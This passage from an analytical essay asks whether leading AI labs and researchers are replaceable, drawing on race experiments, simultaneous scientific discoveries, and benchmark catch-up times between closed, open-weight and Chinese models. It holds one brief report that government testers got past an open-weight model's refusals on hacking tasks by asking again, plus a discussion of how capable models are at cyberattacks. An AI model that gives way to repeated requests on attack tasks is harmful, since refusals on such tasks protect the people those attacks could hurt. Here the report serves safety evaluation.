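The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player in front won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of that player's moves that were Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

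The main analysis covers 338 people, who chose Unsafe 58% of the time from the second round on. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that players would be more careful with a 90% maximum than with 60%, and that their general attitude to risk would influence their choices, but neither prediction held. Players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time at both levels. The figure was 64% with a 10% maximum, but that comparison is less reliable because the researchers added the group later and it had a much higher proportion of South Africans.

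Players tended to match their rival's last move. This was the clearest pattern, but the researchers found it only after their planned tests had failed. The odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high after the rival had done so, which would raise a 50% chance to 70%. This doesn't prove that players were reacting to each other, because two bold players who happen to be paired will produce the same pattern. The association is weaker in the analysis planned in advance, which allows for such differences between pairs. For players whose own last move was Safe, the odds ratio falls from about 1.9 to 1.3, and the result narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance (*p* = 0.057).

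The evidence that falling behind made players less careful is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each additional step behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third (*p* = 0.048), the direction formal race models predict. This effect was significant only with an adjustment for players' first moves. After a player's own Unsafe move, the estimated effect was reversed, with players who were ahead more likely to choose Unsafe again.

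Since every player had a rival throughout, the experiment can't show how people would act if they doubted that anyone else was racing. But its payoffs do show how much the better choice can depend on what a player expects the rival to do. Suppose the maximum risk is 60% and a player must keep to one option for the whole race, which lasts nine rounds on average. If the rival always chooses Safe, the player earns 59 points with Safe and about 49 with Unsafe. If the rival always chooses Unsafe, the player earns about 5 with Safe and about 27 with Unsafe. Safe is therefore better only for a player who is at least two-thirds sure that the rival will choose it too. Two players who each doubt the other will both choose Unsafe, and the result will seem to confirm their doubts.

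### How the belief can create the substitute

The mouse experiment suggests how far this process could go. From participants' choices and beliefs, Falk and colleagues estimated that 9% would kill eight mice for €10 if the decision were theirs alone. In a group of eight such people, each has about a 52% chance of being pivotal, meaning that the other seven all refuse. That roughly halves the expected harm of taking the money, so by the same estimates 22% would take it. Each person's chance of being pivotal then drops to 17%, and 55% take it. Repeating the calculation once more raises the figure to 86%, and the rest refuse whatever others do.

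The share of the harm caused by the belief depends on how many people would have taken the money without it. If 46% would, as when a single mouse was at stake, 99% of groups would contain at least one such person, so the belief that someone would do it would be true before anyone acted on it. If only 9% would, 53% of groups would contain such a person, and nearly half the groups would save their mice if nobody reasoned about what the others would do.

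The same distinction matters when AI labs justify their work by saying that others would do it anyway, as the founders of several labs have. Some rivals might go ahead even if they expected to be alone, as George's zealous competitor would, while others might do so only because they expect everyone else to. A lab deciding alone may face both kinds of rival, but the second kind would stop if there were an agreement to stop that the labs trusted.

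We can't infer from laboratory games how many AI companies or states are of each kind. The stakes were a few pounds or euros, and larger ones could make people either more scrupulous or less. The players were anonymous individuals who couldn't negotiate, whereas companies answer to investors and regulators, and states can sign treaties and inspect one another. In the race experiment, a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, while an accident with advanced AI could hurt people who had no part in the decision.

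Replacing a participant in the games was also much easier than replacing a frontier lab. Any participant could take the money or make the next trade with a click. A company that wants to replace a leading lab needs chips, skilled researchers and often years of preparation, even if everyone believes it will step in.

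## Simultaneous discoveries and the loss of leading researchers

Many scientists have had real substitutes, others who made the same discovery. Newton and Leibniz each invented calculus, and Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace each arrived at natural selection. Sociologists call such cases multiples, and for over a century have used them to argue that discoveries happen when the conditions are right, regardless of who is there to make them.

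William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published the best-known list of simultaneous discoveries in 1922. According to Kelly (2010), they searched scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks for parallel discoveries made between 1420 and 1901. AcaWiki's *Are Inventions Inevitable?* puts their total at 148. Five inventors claimed the steamboat and at least six claimed the electric railway. Ogburn and Thomas asked whether the electric railway wasn't inevitable once railways and electric motors existed.

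The economist Carolyn Stein reports that Robert Merton, another sociologist, had assembled 264 multiples by 1961. Merton went further than Ogburn and Thomas. In a passage quoted in the University of Turku's *Classics in Historiography of Science*, he proposed that all discoveries are in principle multiples, so the ones made only once need explaining. He pointed to Henry Cavendish, who left unpublished many discoveries that other scientists later made without knowing of his work. Cavendish's case comes close to a test of whether a scientist's results would reappear if they were removed.

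Two years later, Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, warned that if funders cut the number of teams on a problem to avoid "wasteful duplication", the discovery might stop being inevitable, at least for a while. People who cite him often omit this condition. Historians seldom know how many others tried and failed to make a discovery. Merton also thought that the usual choice between heroic geniuses and dispensable ones was false, since others would eventually remake a genius's discoveries, but it would take a considerable number of them to do it. In the race model, losing a genius would be like losing several teams at once.

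### Chance and inevitability

The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton, in *Select Publication Abstracts*, summarises two studies that treat multiples (discoveries made independently by more than one person) as the product of chance. If many people each have a small probability of making a discovery, and on average *m* of them do, the number who succeed follows a Poisson distribution. Simonton found in 1978 that this distribution predicts almost all the variation in the number of discoverers across the cases listed by Merton and by Ogburn and Thomas. In 1979 he compared chance, genius and the spirit of the times as explanations, using 579 multiples and 789 scientists and inventors. Chance was the best explanation, followed by the spirit of the times.

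Merton's own counts show how good the fit is. The right-hand column below gives what a Poisson distribution with *m* = 1 predicts for 264 multiples:

| Independent discoverers | Merton's list | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 179 | 184 |
| 3 | 51 | 61 |
| 4 | 17 | 15 |
| 5 or more | 17 | 4 |

The same distribution implies about 368 discoveries that only one person made and another 368 that were within reach but nobody made, neither of which can appear in a list of multiples.

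In a later book chapter, *Is isolation or networking the pathway to genius?*, Simonton (2018) argues that the evidence on simultaneous discoveries refutes determinism, the view that the times make discoveries inevitable. If determinism were true, he argues, many people should independently make each discovery, yet discoveries made by two people far outnumber those made by more. He concludes that physics would look very different if Newton or Einstein had died in infancy.

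That doesn't follow from the model. Replaceability depends on whether at least one other person would have succeeded, and the chance of that is

1 − *e*<sup>−*m*</sup>

or 63% when *m* = 1. A discovery can owe a lot to luck and still be more likely than not to have a substitute. The bottom row of the table also suggests that *m* isn't the same for every discovery. Far more cases than expected have five or more discoverers, as they would if some problems attracted a crowd.

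Simonton reports that a fifth of multiples fell within a single year, while in more than a third it took a decade or longer for all the claims to come in. The average gap shrank from about 86 years in the sixteenth century to about two in the twentieth. Faster communication shortens this average even if substitutes are no faster, because once news travels quickly, nobody spends 30 years rediscovering what is already in print, and the long gaps disappear from the record. The recent average therefore doesn't show that losing a scientist now delays a discovery by two years.

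Some multiple discoveries weren't independent. Chester Moore Hall invented a lens that corrected colour distortion and kept it secret. John Dollond patented the same device three decades later, but he had heard of Hall's lens and so knew the problem had a solution. He might have given up if Hall hadn't invented it first.

### What counts as the same discovery

Ogburn and Thomas never said precisely what makes two discoveries the same, and INSEAD Knowledge's *Innovation Plucked from the Zeitgeist* reports that they were harshly criticized for it. The two versions of calculus illustrate the difficulty. Simonton describes Newton's as so cumbersome that it held back abstract mathematics in England for more than a century. Students everywhere now learn Leibniz's. If Leibniz had never lived, calculus would have been discovered no later, because Newton already had it, but its character would have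 been very different.

Researchers can also notice something without pursuing it. Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays in 1895 after seeing his own bones on a photographic plate, but anyone with a Crookes tube could have made the discovery. *Multiple Discovery* (Ione, 1999) recounts that two men in Pennsylvania had made similar pictures six years earlier and filed them away. William Crookes, whose tubes produced the rays, found that photographic plates fogged near them and returned the tubes to the manufacturer as defective.

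Modern databases allow stricter comparisons. The management scholar Michaël Bikard wrote an algorithm that looks for pairs of papers that other scientists regularly cite side by side, reasoning that those scientists credit both papers with the same finding. It has found 10,927 pairs, and INSEAD Knowledge lists four measures of how alike the papers in each pair are, including the similarity of their text and the number of months between them.

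Simultaneous discoveries let researchers hold a discovery constant and vary who made it. In his doctoral thesis, *Essays on the Production and Commercialization of New Scientific Knowledge*, Bikard (2013) studied 39 discoveries that a university and a company had made at the same time. The company's version had more influence on later inventions, which is a character effect.

### How often somebody else is close behind

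Measuring how common simultaneous discoveries are requires data on every project in a field, including the ones that lost, so lists of famous cases aren't enough. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found nearly complete data in structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Journals require them to deposit each structure in a shared database, which keeps it secret until release, usually two to six months later. A team that deposits a structure before a rival releases a nearly identical one must have finished without seeing the rival's result.

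One such race involved an enzyme complex that helps to clear toxins. A team at the University of California, Irvine, deposited a structure of the complex on 27 March 2013, and a team at Leiden University deposited another on 3 April. The Irvine structure became public on 19 June and the Leiden structure on 21 August. The Leiden team described the arrangement of the proteins in the two structures as essentially identical. Without the Irvine team, biologists would have had the same result nine weeks later.

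Hill and Stein identified 1,611 races of this kind that took place between 1999 and 2017, involving 3,279 of 67,297 projects, or about 5%. In a survey, structural biologists estimated a 27% chance that a rival would beat them between submission and publication, but the actual figure was about 3%.

The 5% figure includes only rivals who had already finished. Hill and Stein could also trace some teams that were partway through when they were beaten. Those teams took 1.4 years longer to deposit than teams that lost at the last stage, and they tended to add further structures and to write more about what the protein does. Without the winner, they would presumably have published the basic structure themselves, and some of that extra work would not have been done. Competition also reduces quality. Kellogg Insight (2025) reports that scientists in the most contested protein races deposited their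 results two months sooner than others, and that their work was significantly worse.

Rates in other fields are similar or lower. Clancy reviews several in *How common is independent discovery?*. He infers from a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics that a rival pre-empted about 2.5% of projects. Until 2013, the American patent office held proceedings to decide between rival inventors, and these disputes affected about 0.02% of successful applications.

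Clancy then asks how long an abandoned idea would go unpublished. If somebody else has a 2 to 3% chance of publishing it each year, there is a 54 to 67% chance that nobody will have done so after 20 years. At 10% a year, that chance falls to 12%. Clancy says the assumption of a constant rate is crude, since later work may bring researchers closer to an idea or lead everyone away from it.

The history of isolated scientific communities suggests that long gaps between one group's discovery and another's do occur. When American and Soviet mathematicians could talk freely again around 1990, Persi Diaconis of Harvard got help with a problem that had stumped him for 20 years. He had already asked everyone in America who might know, but Soviet mathematicians had done a great deal of work on such problems.

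Simultaneous discovery is more common for work that looks important beforehand. In the protein data, the most popular target drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical one. Structures that several teams solved earned 26 citations in five years, against 17 for the rest. Clancy concludes that there is plenty of redundancy in the core of scientific knowledge but little in the minor details. He thinks the discoveries most easily missed are those whose importance becomes clear only later, because few people are looking for them. This seems the best reading of the evidence, and it explains why Merton found multiples everywhere among famous discoveries even though ordinary papers have almost none.

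### When a leading scientist dies

Each rediscovery concerns a single result, but a leading scientist also trains people, suggests ideas to colleagues and steers a field. To measure these contributions, economists have studied what happens when a leading scientist dies.

*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2010) tracked the co-authors of 112 eminent life scientists who died prematurely and unexpectedly. After a star's death, the co-authors' quality-adjusted publication rate fell by 5 to 8% on average and stayed down. When researchers lose a colleague because their field is declining, they would publish less anyway. Sudden deaths are unrelated to the state of the field, so comparing these co-authors with those of stars who lived makes it much easier to isolate the effect of the loss.

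That is a modest loss for any one collaborator. But if a star had 40 collaborators, their combined loss would equal the entire output of two or three people, in addition to the loss of the star's own work. The decline was concentrated among collaborators who worked on topics close to the star's. Physical and social closeness mattered less, which suggests that losing the star's ideas hurt collaborators more than losing a nearby colleague's help or a patron's support.

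These results describe the people around the star but don't show whether anyone else took up the work. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examined that question. From 12,935 elite life scientists, it identified 452 who had died while still active. It used an algorithm that finds related articles to define each small subfield in which a star had worked, then compared those subfields with similar ones whose stars were still alive.

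Papers by the star's former collaborators fell by about a fifth, but papers by everyone else rose by about 8%, and total output in the affected subfields did not fall. The two changes can cancel out. For example, if collaborators had been writing 28 of every 100 papers in a subfield, the subfield would lose between five and six papers from them and gain about as many from others.

Much of the increase came from outsiders to the subfield, who built on a different body of earlier research and whose papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders had been reluctant to challenge a field's leader while the leader was alive. Other researchers could replace the stars' output of papers, but each star had considerable influence over which questions the field pursued, and that influence sometimes held back good work.

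Both studies measure the effect of losing scientists who had already done much of the work that made them eminent, including training students and publishing their methods. If the same people had never entered science, the effect could have been much larger, or someone else might have taken their place decades earlier. A scientist who dies is also lost to the whole field, whereas an AI researcher who leaves a lab usually keeps working, often for a competitor.

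### Near-simultaneous inventions in machine learning

Machine learning has also had independent discoveries of the same idea. One example is backpropagation, which works out how much each connection in a neural network contributed to an error, so that training can adjust them all. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (1986), by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams, made it famous. Yann LeCun had published a version in 1985, and David Parker had described another in a technical report the same year. Paul Werbos had proposed training networks this way in his 1974 thesis, and Seppo Linnainmaa had set out the underlying method of calculating derivatives in 1970.

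If any one of the three teams of 1985 and 1986 had not existed, the field would still have had backpropagation by about the same date. But Werbos's thesis had been available for more than a decade and had changed little. This fits Merton's argument that repeated discoveries are useful because the first announcement often goes unnoticed. The 1986 paper added a demonstration that networks trained in this way learned useful internal representations, and a researcher who persuades a field to use an idea may be harder to replace than one who has it first.

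The variational autoencoder is a clearer case. It is a neural network that compresses data into a few random variables and can generate new examples from them. Diederik Kingma and Max Welling posted their paper on it on 20 December 2013. Danilo Rezende, Shakir Mohamed and Daan Wierstra posted theirs 27 days later. Both teams found the same way of rewriting a random draw so that backpropagation could pass through it. As with the enzyme complex, the second team had clearly done the work already, so losing the first team would have delayed the discovery by about a month.

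There was no such simultaneous discovery of the transformer, the design behind most of today's large language models. Eight researchers, most of them at Google, introduced it in June 2017 in *Attention Is All You Need*. Translation systems of the time mostly used recurrent networks, which process a sentence one word at a time and are therefore slow to train. The transformer dropped recurrence and relies on attention, which lets the network relate each word directly to every other word in the sentence. It can process all the words in parallel.

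Most of the ideas behind the transformer already existed. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio added attention to a recurrent translation system in 2014. In 2016 a group at Google that included Jakob Uszkoreit, who later co-wrote the transformer paper, used attention without recurrence to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Rivals were also trying to remove recurrence. In May 2017, five weeks before the transformer paper, researchers at Facebook published a translation system that used convolutions, a technique from image recognition, and could also process words in parallel. The transformer outperformed this system, which had itself outperformed Google's previous recurrent one.

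Faster translation without recurrence already existed when "Attention Is All You Need" appeared, so it did not depend on that paper. It is less certain that anyone else would soon have built a network from attention alone. The paper's note on contributions credits Jakob Uszkoreit with proposing to replace recurrence with self-attention and Noam Shazeer with several of the components that made it work, so even within the team the pieces came from different people. Many groups were working with attention by then, so a delay of a year or two seems more plausible than a decade, though nobody can check that judgement.

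Clancy's distinction applies here. Better translation looked important in advance, so many researchers worked on it. Only afterwards did it become clear that the transformer mattered more as a design that kept improving as developers made it larger and trained it on more text. A convolutional network might have taken its place in translation without scaling as well, in which case the field would have lost more than the five weeks suggest.

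### High pay and departing founders

The amounts that companies pay for AI researchers are hard to explain if researchers are replaceable. In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. That summer, the New York Times reported that Meta had offered Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, about $125 million over four years. When he turned that down, Meta offered about $250 million, and he accepted.

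Such offers are evidence against perfect replaceability, since a company that could hire someone equally good for a hundredth of the price would presumably do so. They are otherwise hard to interpret, because Deitke's abilities did not double between the two offers, so at least one offer was far from what he was worth to Meta.

When a company spends billions on AI, a slightly better researcher can be worth millions to it, so even pay that exactly matched a researcher's value to the company would be weak evidence of their effect on when advanced AI arrives. Meta expected at the time to spend $66 billion to $72 billion on capital projects in 2025, mostly for AI. A researcher who made that spending 0.1% more productive would add about $70 million of value a year, enough to cover the larger offer. But a 0.1% increase in speed would bring a year's progress forward by only about nine hours.

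A bid also measures what a company gains by having the researcher instead of leaving them with a rival. Part of that gain may be the rival's loss, and part may be what the recruit knows about the rival's methods. Neither measures how much the field would lose if the researcher retired. That loss might be large, but the bidding would look much the same if it were almost nothing.

The departure of leading researchers is a more direct test of replaceability. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 with eleven others, most of them experienced researchers from leading labs. Kyle Kosic left for OpenAI in 2024, Christian Szegedy left in February 2025, and Igor Babuschkin left in August 2025. Greg Yang, Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba followed in early 2026, and by the end of March, according to press reports, all eleven had left. The company kept releasing models through the earlier departures, including Grok 4 five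 months after Szegedy left and Grok 4.1 three months after Babuschkin left.

The founders' departures from xAI are much weaker evidence than the deaths of life scientists, because those deaths came without warning, while founders choose when to leave. They may stay until a project is finished, or go because the company no longer needs them, and either would make them look more replaceable than they were. They may also go because things are going badly, which would make them look less replaceable. By the time they left, much of what they knew was in xAI's code or known to the people they had hired, and the company still had its chips and money. The releases show that a well-funded lab can keep going after losing several of its founders, but not how good its models would have been had they stayed.

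### AI that does research

Until recently, only another researcher could substitute for a researcher, but AI is starting to change that. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so the exact percentage is somewhat uncertain, but the ratings would have to be very inaccurate to account for a rise of that size.

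Leading a quarter of the work doesn't mean Claude could replace any given quarter of the researchers, because it may have taken on the most routine projects, which were the easiest to reassign. On most accounts, a good researcher's sense of which experiment to run next is harder to replace.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) compared Claude Opus 5.5 with human experts on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model or the expert designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while the same coding agent ran the experiments, so differences in programming skill didn't affect the comparison. Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task from the 24 recruited experts. Models' efficiency on this measure had been doubling about every three months since December 2025.

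That makes most individual researchers easier to replace. A lab that loses someone with good judgement about experiments can now replace some of that judgement by running a model for longer. But *TasteVal* set the tasks, so it didn't test whether a model would have picked them. Uszkoreit's contribution to the transformer was to propose removing a component that most of his field took for granted. How often models do the same is an open question.

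Copies of a model may also be less likely than the same number of people to catch what one of them misses. In Simonton's account, scientists make different discoveries partly because each has absorbed a different sample of their field's knowledge. A thousand copies of Claude all have the same training. They give a lab a great deal of redundancy on any problem it has chosen to work on, but if one copy overlooks an anomaly, as Crookes did with his fogged plates, the others are more likely to overlook it too.

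As models take over more of the work, a lab depends less on particular people and more on the model and the compute that runs it. A researcher who resigns from a leading lab loses access to both, and a rival doesn't gain either one by hiring that researcher.

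## How quickly rivals match a leading lab

A rival that wants to replace a leading lab has to build a comparable model, and the release dates of past models give some idea of how long that takes. To measure catch-up time, researchers choose a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) or an index that combines several. They then count the days from the leader's first release of a model with a given score to a rival's first release of one that scores at least as high.

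Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures how long open-weight models take to match closed ones, whose developers keep the parameters private. It uses an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on one scale. On 4 November 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the parameters of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scores 337. Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released on 1 September, was the first publicly released closed model to reach that level, so the catch-up time was 64 days.

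By 3 December Kimi was still the best open-weight model, but Anthropic had moved on to Claude Fable 5.2, which scores 368. Raschka puts the open-weight gap on that day at 93 days, the time since Fable 5.1 appeared. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scores 323, a level Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier. The 93-day gap is the age of the best capability anyone can download, so it grows daily until a better open-weight model comes out, whereas the 64 days are how long one particular lead lasted.

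We can't tell from either number how long the current leader will stay ahead, since nobody knows when an open-weight model will score 368. yaroslavvb (2026) points out in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that the lag at a given level isn't the distance to the frontier. In June, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 51 on another Artificial Analysis index, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model by then scored 60. Averages of completed catch-ups also leave out every lead that no rival has closed, and the longest leads are the most likely to be missing.

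### Why the estimates differ

Other general measures give similar lags. *Open-weight models*, a collection of estimates by the research group Epoch AI, lists an average gap of three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. In June, Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* extended a trend line and projected that the gap would reach zero on 3 December, the day Raschka measured it at 93 days. Across 18 benchmarks, Dborin found a gap of just under five months that did not change over time.

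The measured lag can vary greatly with the index used. On Raschka's index, Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in July 2024, which puts it level with OpenAI's GPT-4o, released on 13 May. SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, combined four benchmarks and found that open-weight models did not match GPT-4o until December 2024, more than seven months after its release. That date counts V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, as a match, although it scored slightly lower than GPT-4o (94.1 against 95.5).

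In cybersecurity the gap is wider. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares models on a version of Epoch AI's index built from hacking tests. The best open-weight model in October 2026, GLM-5.3, scored 160. That falls between the scores Mantell and Stewart (2026) give in *The Epoch Brief* for two closed models, GPT-5.4 (157 in March) and GPT-5.5 (162 in April). They warn that some of these scores rest on only a few tests.

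Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K3, shows that a follower can lag further in some abilities than in others. It was 95 days behind on Raschka's general index when Moonshot released its parameters. British and American government testers examined its hacking ability for NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that it scored 32.2% overall in these tests, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models.

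The British testers, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), also track the lag over time. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short hacking tasks as closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated corporate network that a human expert would need about 20 hours to break through, it got only as far as a model from almost seven months earlier. In 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, published on 8 December 2026, found that Moonshot's newer model performs about as well as an Anthropic model from June, about five months before Kimi's parameters came out.

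These lags also limit how long a closed lab's checks on its users can keep a dangerous ability out of reach. AISI found that the safeguards on recent open-weight models barely hindered its tests. One model occasionally refused a task, and the testers simply asked again.

A lag in months also doesn't show how much less a follower's model can do, because that depends on how fast models are improving. METR, a nonprofit, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, based on how long skilled people need for them. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) fits a lag of 4.4 months between closed and open-weight models to METR's data, and finds that task length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models. Closed models can therefore handle tasks 2<sup>4.4/5.5</sup>, or 1.74, times as long as open-weight models can. If the length doubled every three months, the same lag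 would mean tasks nearly 2.8 times as long.

### Gaps between closed labs and between countries

If one frontier lab disappeared, its closest substitute would probably be another closed lab, and the gaps between closed labs are shorter. Google released Gemini 4 Argon to the public on 13 October 2026. Mantell and Stewart report that it scored 166 on Epoch AI's general index, the same as Claude Fable 5.1, which had been released 42 days earlier. Google had given the model to some partners on 30 September, and counting from that date would shorten the lag to 29 days.

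At that point Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared the lead with 169. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 overtook both on 9 November with 174. Epoch AI estimates that an eight-point gap between open-weight and closed models corresponds to about four months. At the same rate, Anthropic's five-point lead would correspond to about two and a half months.

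When scores are close, it is hard to date precisely when one lab matched another. Bogaart and colleagues estimate a 72% chance that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Opus 5.5, with which it had tied, and a 99% chance that it is more capable than Fable 5.1, which scored three points lower. The date could therefore easily be wrong by some weeks, which matters when the whole gap is only six weeks.

Estimates of how far Chinese models lag the leading American ones range from three to eight months. The lower figure comes from Kimi K3.1 Pro. NIST, the American standards agency, tested DeepSeek V4 on nine benchmarks in five fields and put it about eight months behind. *Chinese AI models have lagged the US frontier by 7 months*, an Epoch AI analysis, gives the average gap since 2023. Limited access to advanced chips is one likely cause of the lag.

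### Unreleased models and worn-out tests

Every figure so far compares models that the public could use. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If the leader holds its models longer before release than the follower does, its true lead is longer than the public one, especially if it deliberately withholds a model. The figures can also overstate the lead. According to AISI, Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its parameters only in November, so it had matched Fable 5.1 at least a few days before the date Raschka counts as the match.

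Benchmarks also stop separating models once the best ones get nearly everything right. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares DeepSeek's R1, a model that works through problems step by step before answering, with smaller models trained on its outputs. AIME and MATH are sets of competition mathematics problems, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions:

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
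|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Trained on R1's outputs | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Trained on R1's outputs | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Trained on R1's outputs | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter model scores almost as high as R1 on MATH but more than 20 points lower on the other two tests. Anyone who judged by MATH alone would wrongly conclude that the smaller model had nearly caught up.

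Followers may also train for well-known tests, either on purpose or because the questions have leaked into their data. NIST tried to avoid this by including two benchmarks whose questions developers could not have trained on. That may partly explain why NIST found a gap of eight months, twice Epoch AI's average for the same spring. Attributing the whole difference to these benchmarks would require further evidence, because NIST tested a single DeepSeek model, while Epoch AI averaged over the best open-weight model at each date.

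### GPT-3 and o1

The time rivals take to match a leading lab can depend heavily on which models an observer counts. OpenAI described GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, on 28 May 2020. In a 2022 report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Ben Cottier studied how other developers came to have similar models. He found that the main obstacle was access to compute, followed by the expertise needed to train such a large model.

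Meta set out to replicate GPT-3 and made the result, OPT-175B, available to researchers in May 2022, almost two years after OpenAI's paper. Rivals with more compute had been much faster. DeepMind trained a larger model, Gopher, in November and December 2020 but did not publish it until December 2021. It published Gopher 18 months after OpenAI's paper but had the model after about seven. Without GPT-3, outsiders in mid-2021 might have thought nobody was close to such a model, even though DeepMind had already trained one.

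OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. The lag between them is 130 days in Raschka's index. But o1-preview scored only about 45% on AIME. The full version of o1, which did nearly as well as R1, came out on 5 December, 46 days before R1. OpenAI had already published a score of 74% for the full version in September, though, so the 46-day figure understates DeepSeek's lag.

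### What followers learn from leaders

As with Lab A and Lab B, none of these intervals is the delay that the leader's absence would have caused. In simple terms:

delay without the leader = catch-up time + time the follower saved − time the follower lost

A leading lab saves its rivals time through spillovers and costs them time by competing for staff and chips. If a rival matches a capability four months after the leader, having saved six months by learning from the leader and lost one month to competition for staff, then the leader's absence would have delayed the capability by nine months (4 + 6 − 1).

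Epoch AI describes several ways that rivals save time in catching up. Researchers gossip and change employers, and labs reconstruct methods from public information. Simply knowing that something works can persuade a lab to put its best people on it. A small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release, although DeepMind had made little information public. Several labs released reasoning models within months of o1, some with several times less training compute.

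Distillation, or training on a leader's outputs, is the spillover that companies argue about most. Anthropic has accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words) from Claude, while about four billion from DeepSeek's R1 are enough to pass on much of its reasoning skill. Epoch guesses that distillation lets a lab reach a given level of broad ability with several times less compute. That saving wouldn't make up for a tenfold shortage, and Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

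Distillation only partly explains how rivals catch up. The table above shows that smaller models absorb less of what they copy, and a follower still has to do its own training by trial and error to reason well across many kinds of task. The newsletter Interconnects argues that distillation contributed at most a relatively small part of Kimi K3's ability and attributes the rest to Moonshot's work on data, algorithms and training environments, though nobody outside Moonshot can check the proportions.

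*Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reports that in July 2026, 235 companies signed a letter defending distillation as a widely used technique, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation operations". If a crackdown worked and Chinese labs fell further behind, the added lag would give a first estimate of how much time distillation had been saving them.

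If American labs slowed down, the effect on timing could be far larger than the current gap between the United States and China. In *“How many months are Chinese models behind” is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that the important gap is the one that would exist after such a slowdown. They divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part and a part derived from the United States, which includes smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and help from American models with research. The second part would shrink if there were nothing new to copy.

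The same measured lag can mean different delays if the leaders vanish, depending on how fast the followers progress without them. Suppose the leaders gain two index points a month and the followers are eight points behind, a measured lag of four months. The leaders would need a year to gain another 24 points. If they all vanished and the followers kept gaining two points a month, the followers would reach that level in 16 months, four months late. If the followers could manage only one point a month on their own, they would need 32 months and arrive 20 months late.

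This problem is much less serious when one lab leaves and others remain at the frontier, because followers can learn from the remaining labs. It is most serious when only one lab has shown that a new method works.

### Rivals already on the same path

Sometimes a follower catches up too quickly to have learned much from the leader. Epoch AI takes three months as a plausible length for a training run, so even a lab that fully understood a rival's new model on release day would need about that long to match it. Google matched Fable 5.1 in six weeks, so it was presumably already training Gemini 4 Argon when Fable 5.1 came out. Extra training on a leader's outputs could take less time, so a short lag is good evidence of independent work but not proof.

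The clearest recent case is from April 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both appeared. AISI counts their results among the largest jumps in hacking ability it has seen since it began testing in 2023. The models appeared too close together for either lab to have built its own in response to the other's. If either lab had been absent, the other would very probably have reached a similar level at about the same time, although both may have relied on earlier research that they shared.

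In February 2024, seven months before OpenAI released o1-preview, DeepSeek published a method for improving a model's mathematics by rewarding correct answers. It later used that method to train R1, which it released 130 days after o1-preview. Interconnects nevertheless describes R1 as an extremely quick pivot, which suggests that o1 changed DeepSeek's priorities. DeepSeek would probably have built a reasoning model without OpenAI's example, but it would have taken longer because it would first have had to discover for itself that the method was worth using at that scale.

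## Whether founding and funding new labs brought advanced AI forward

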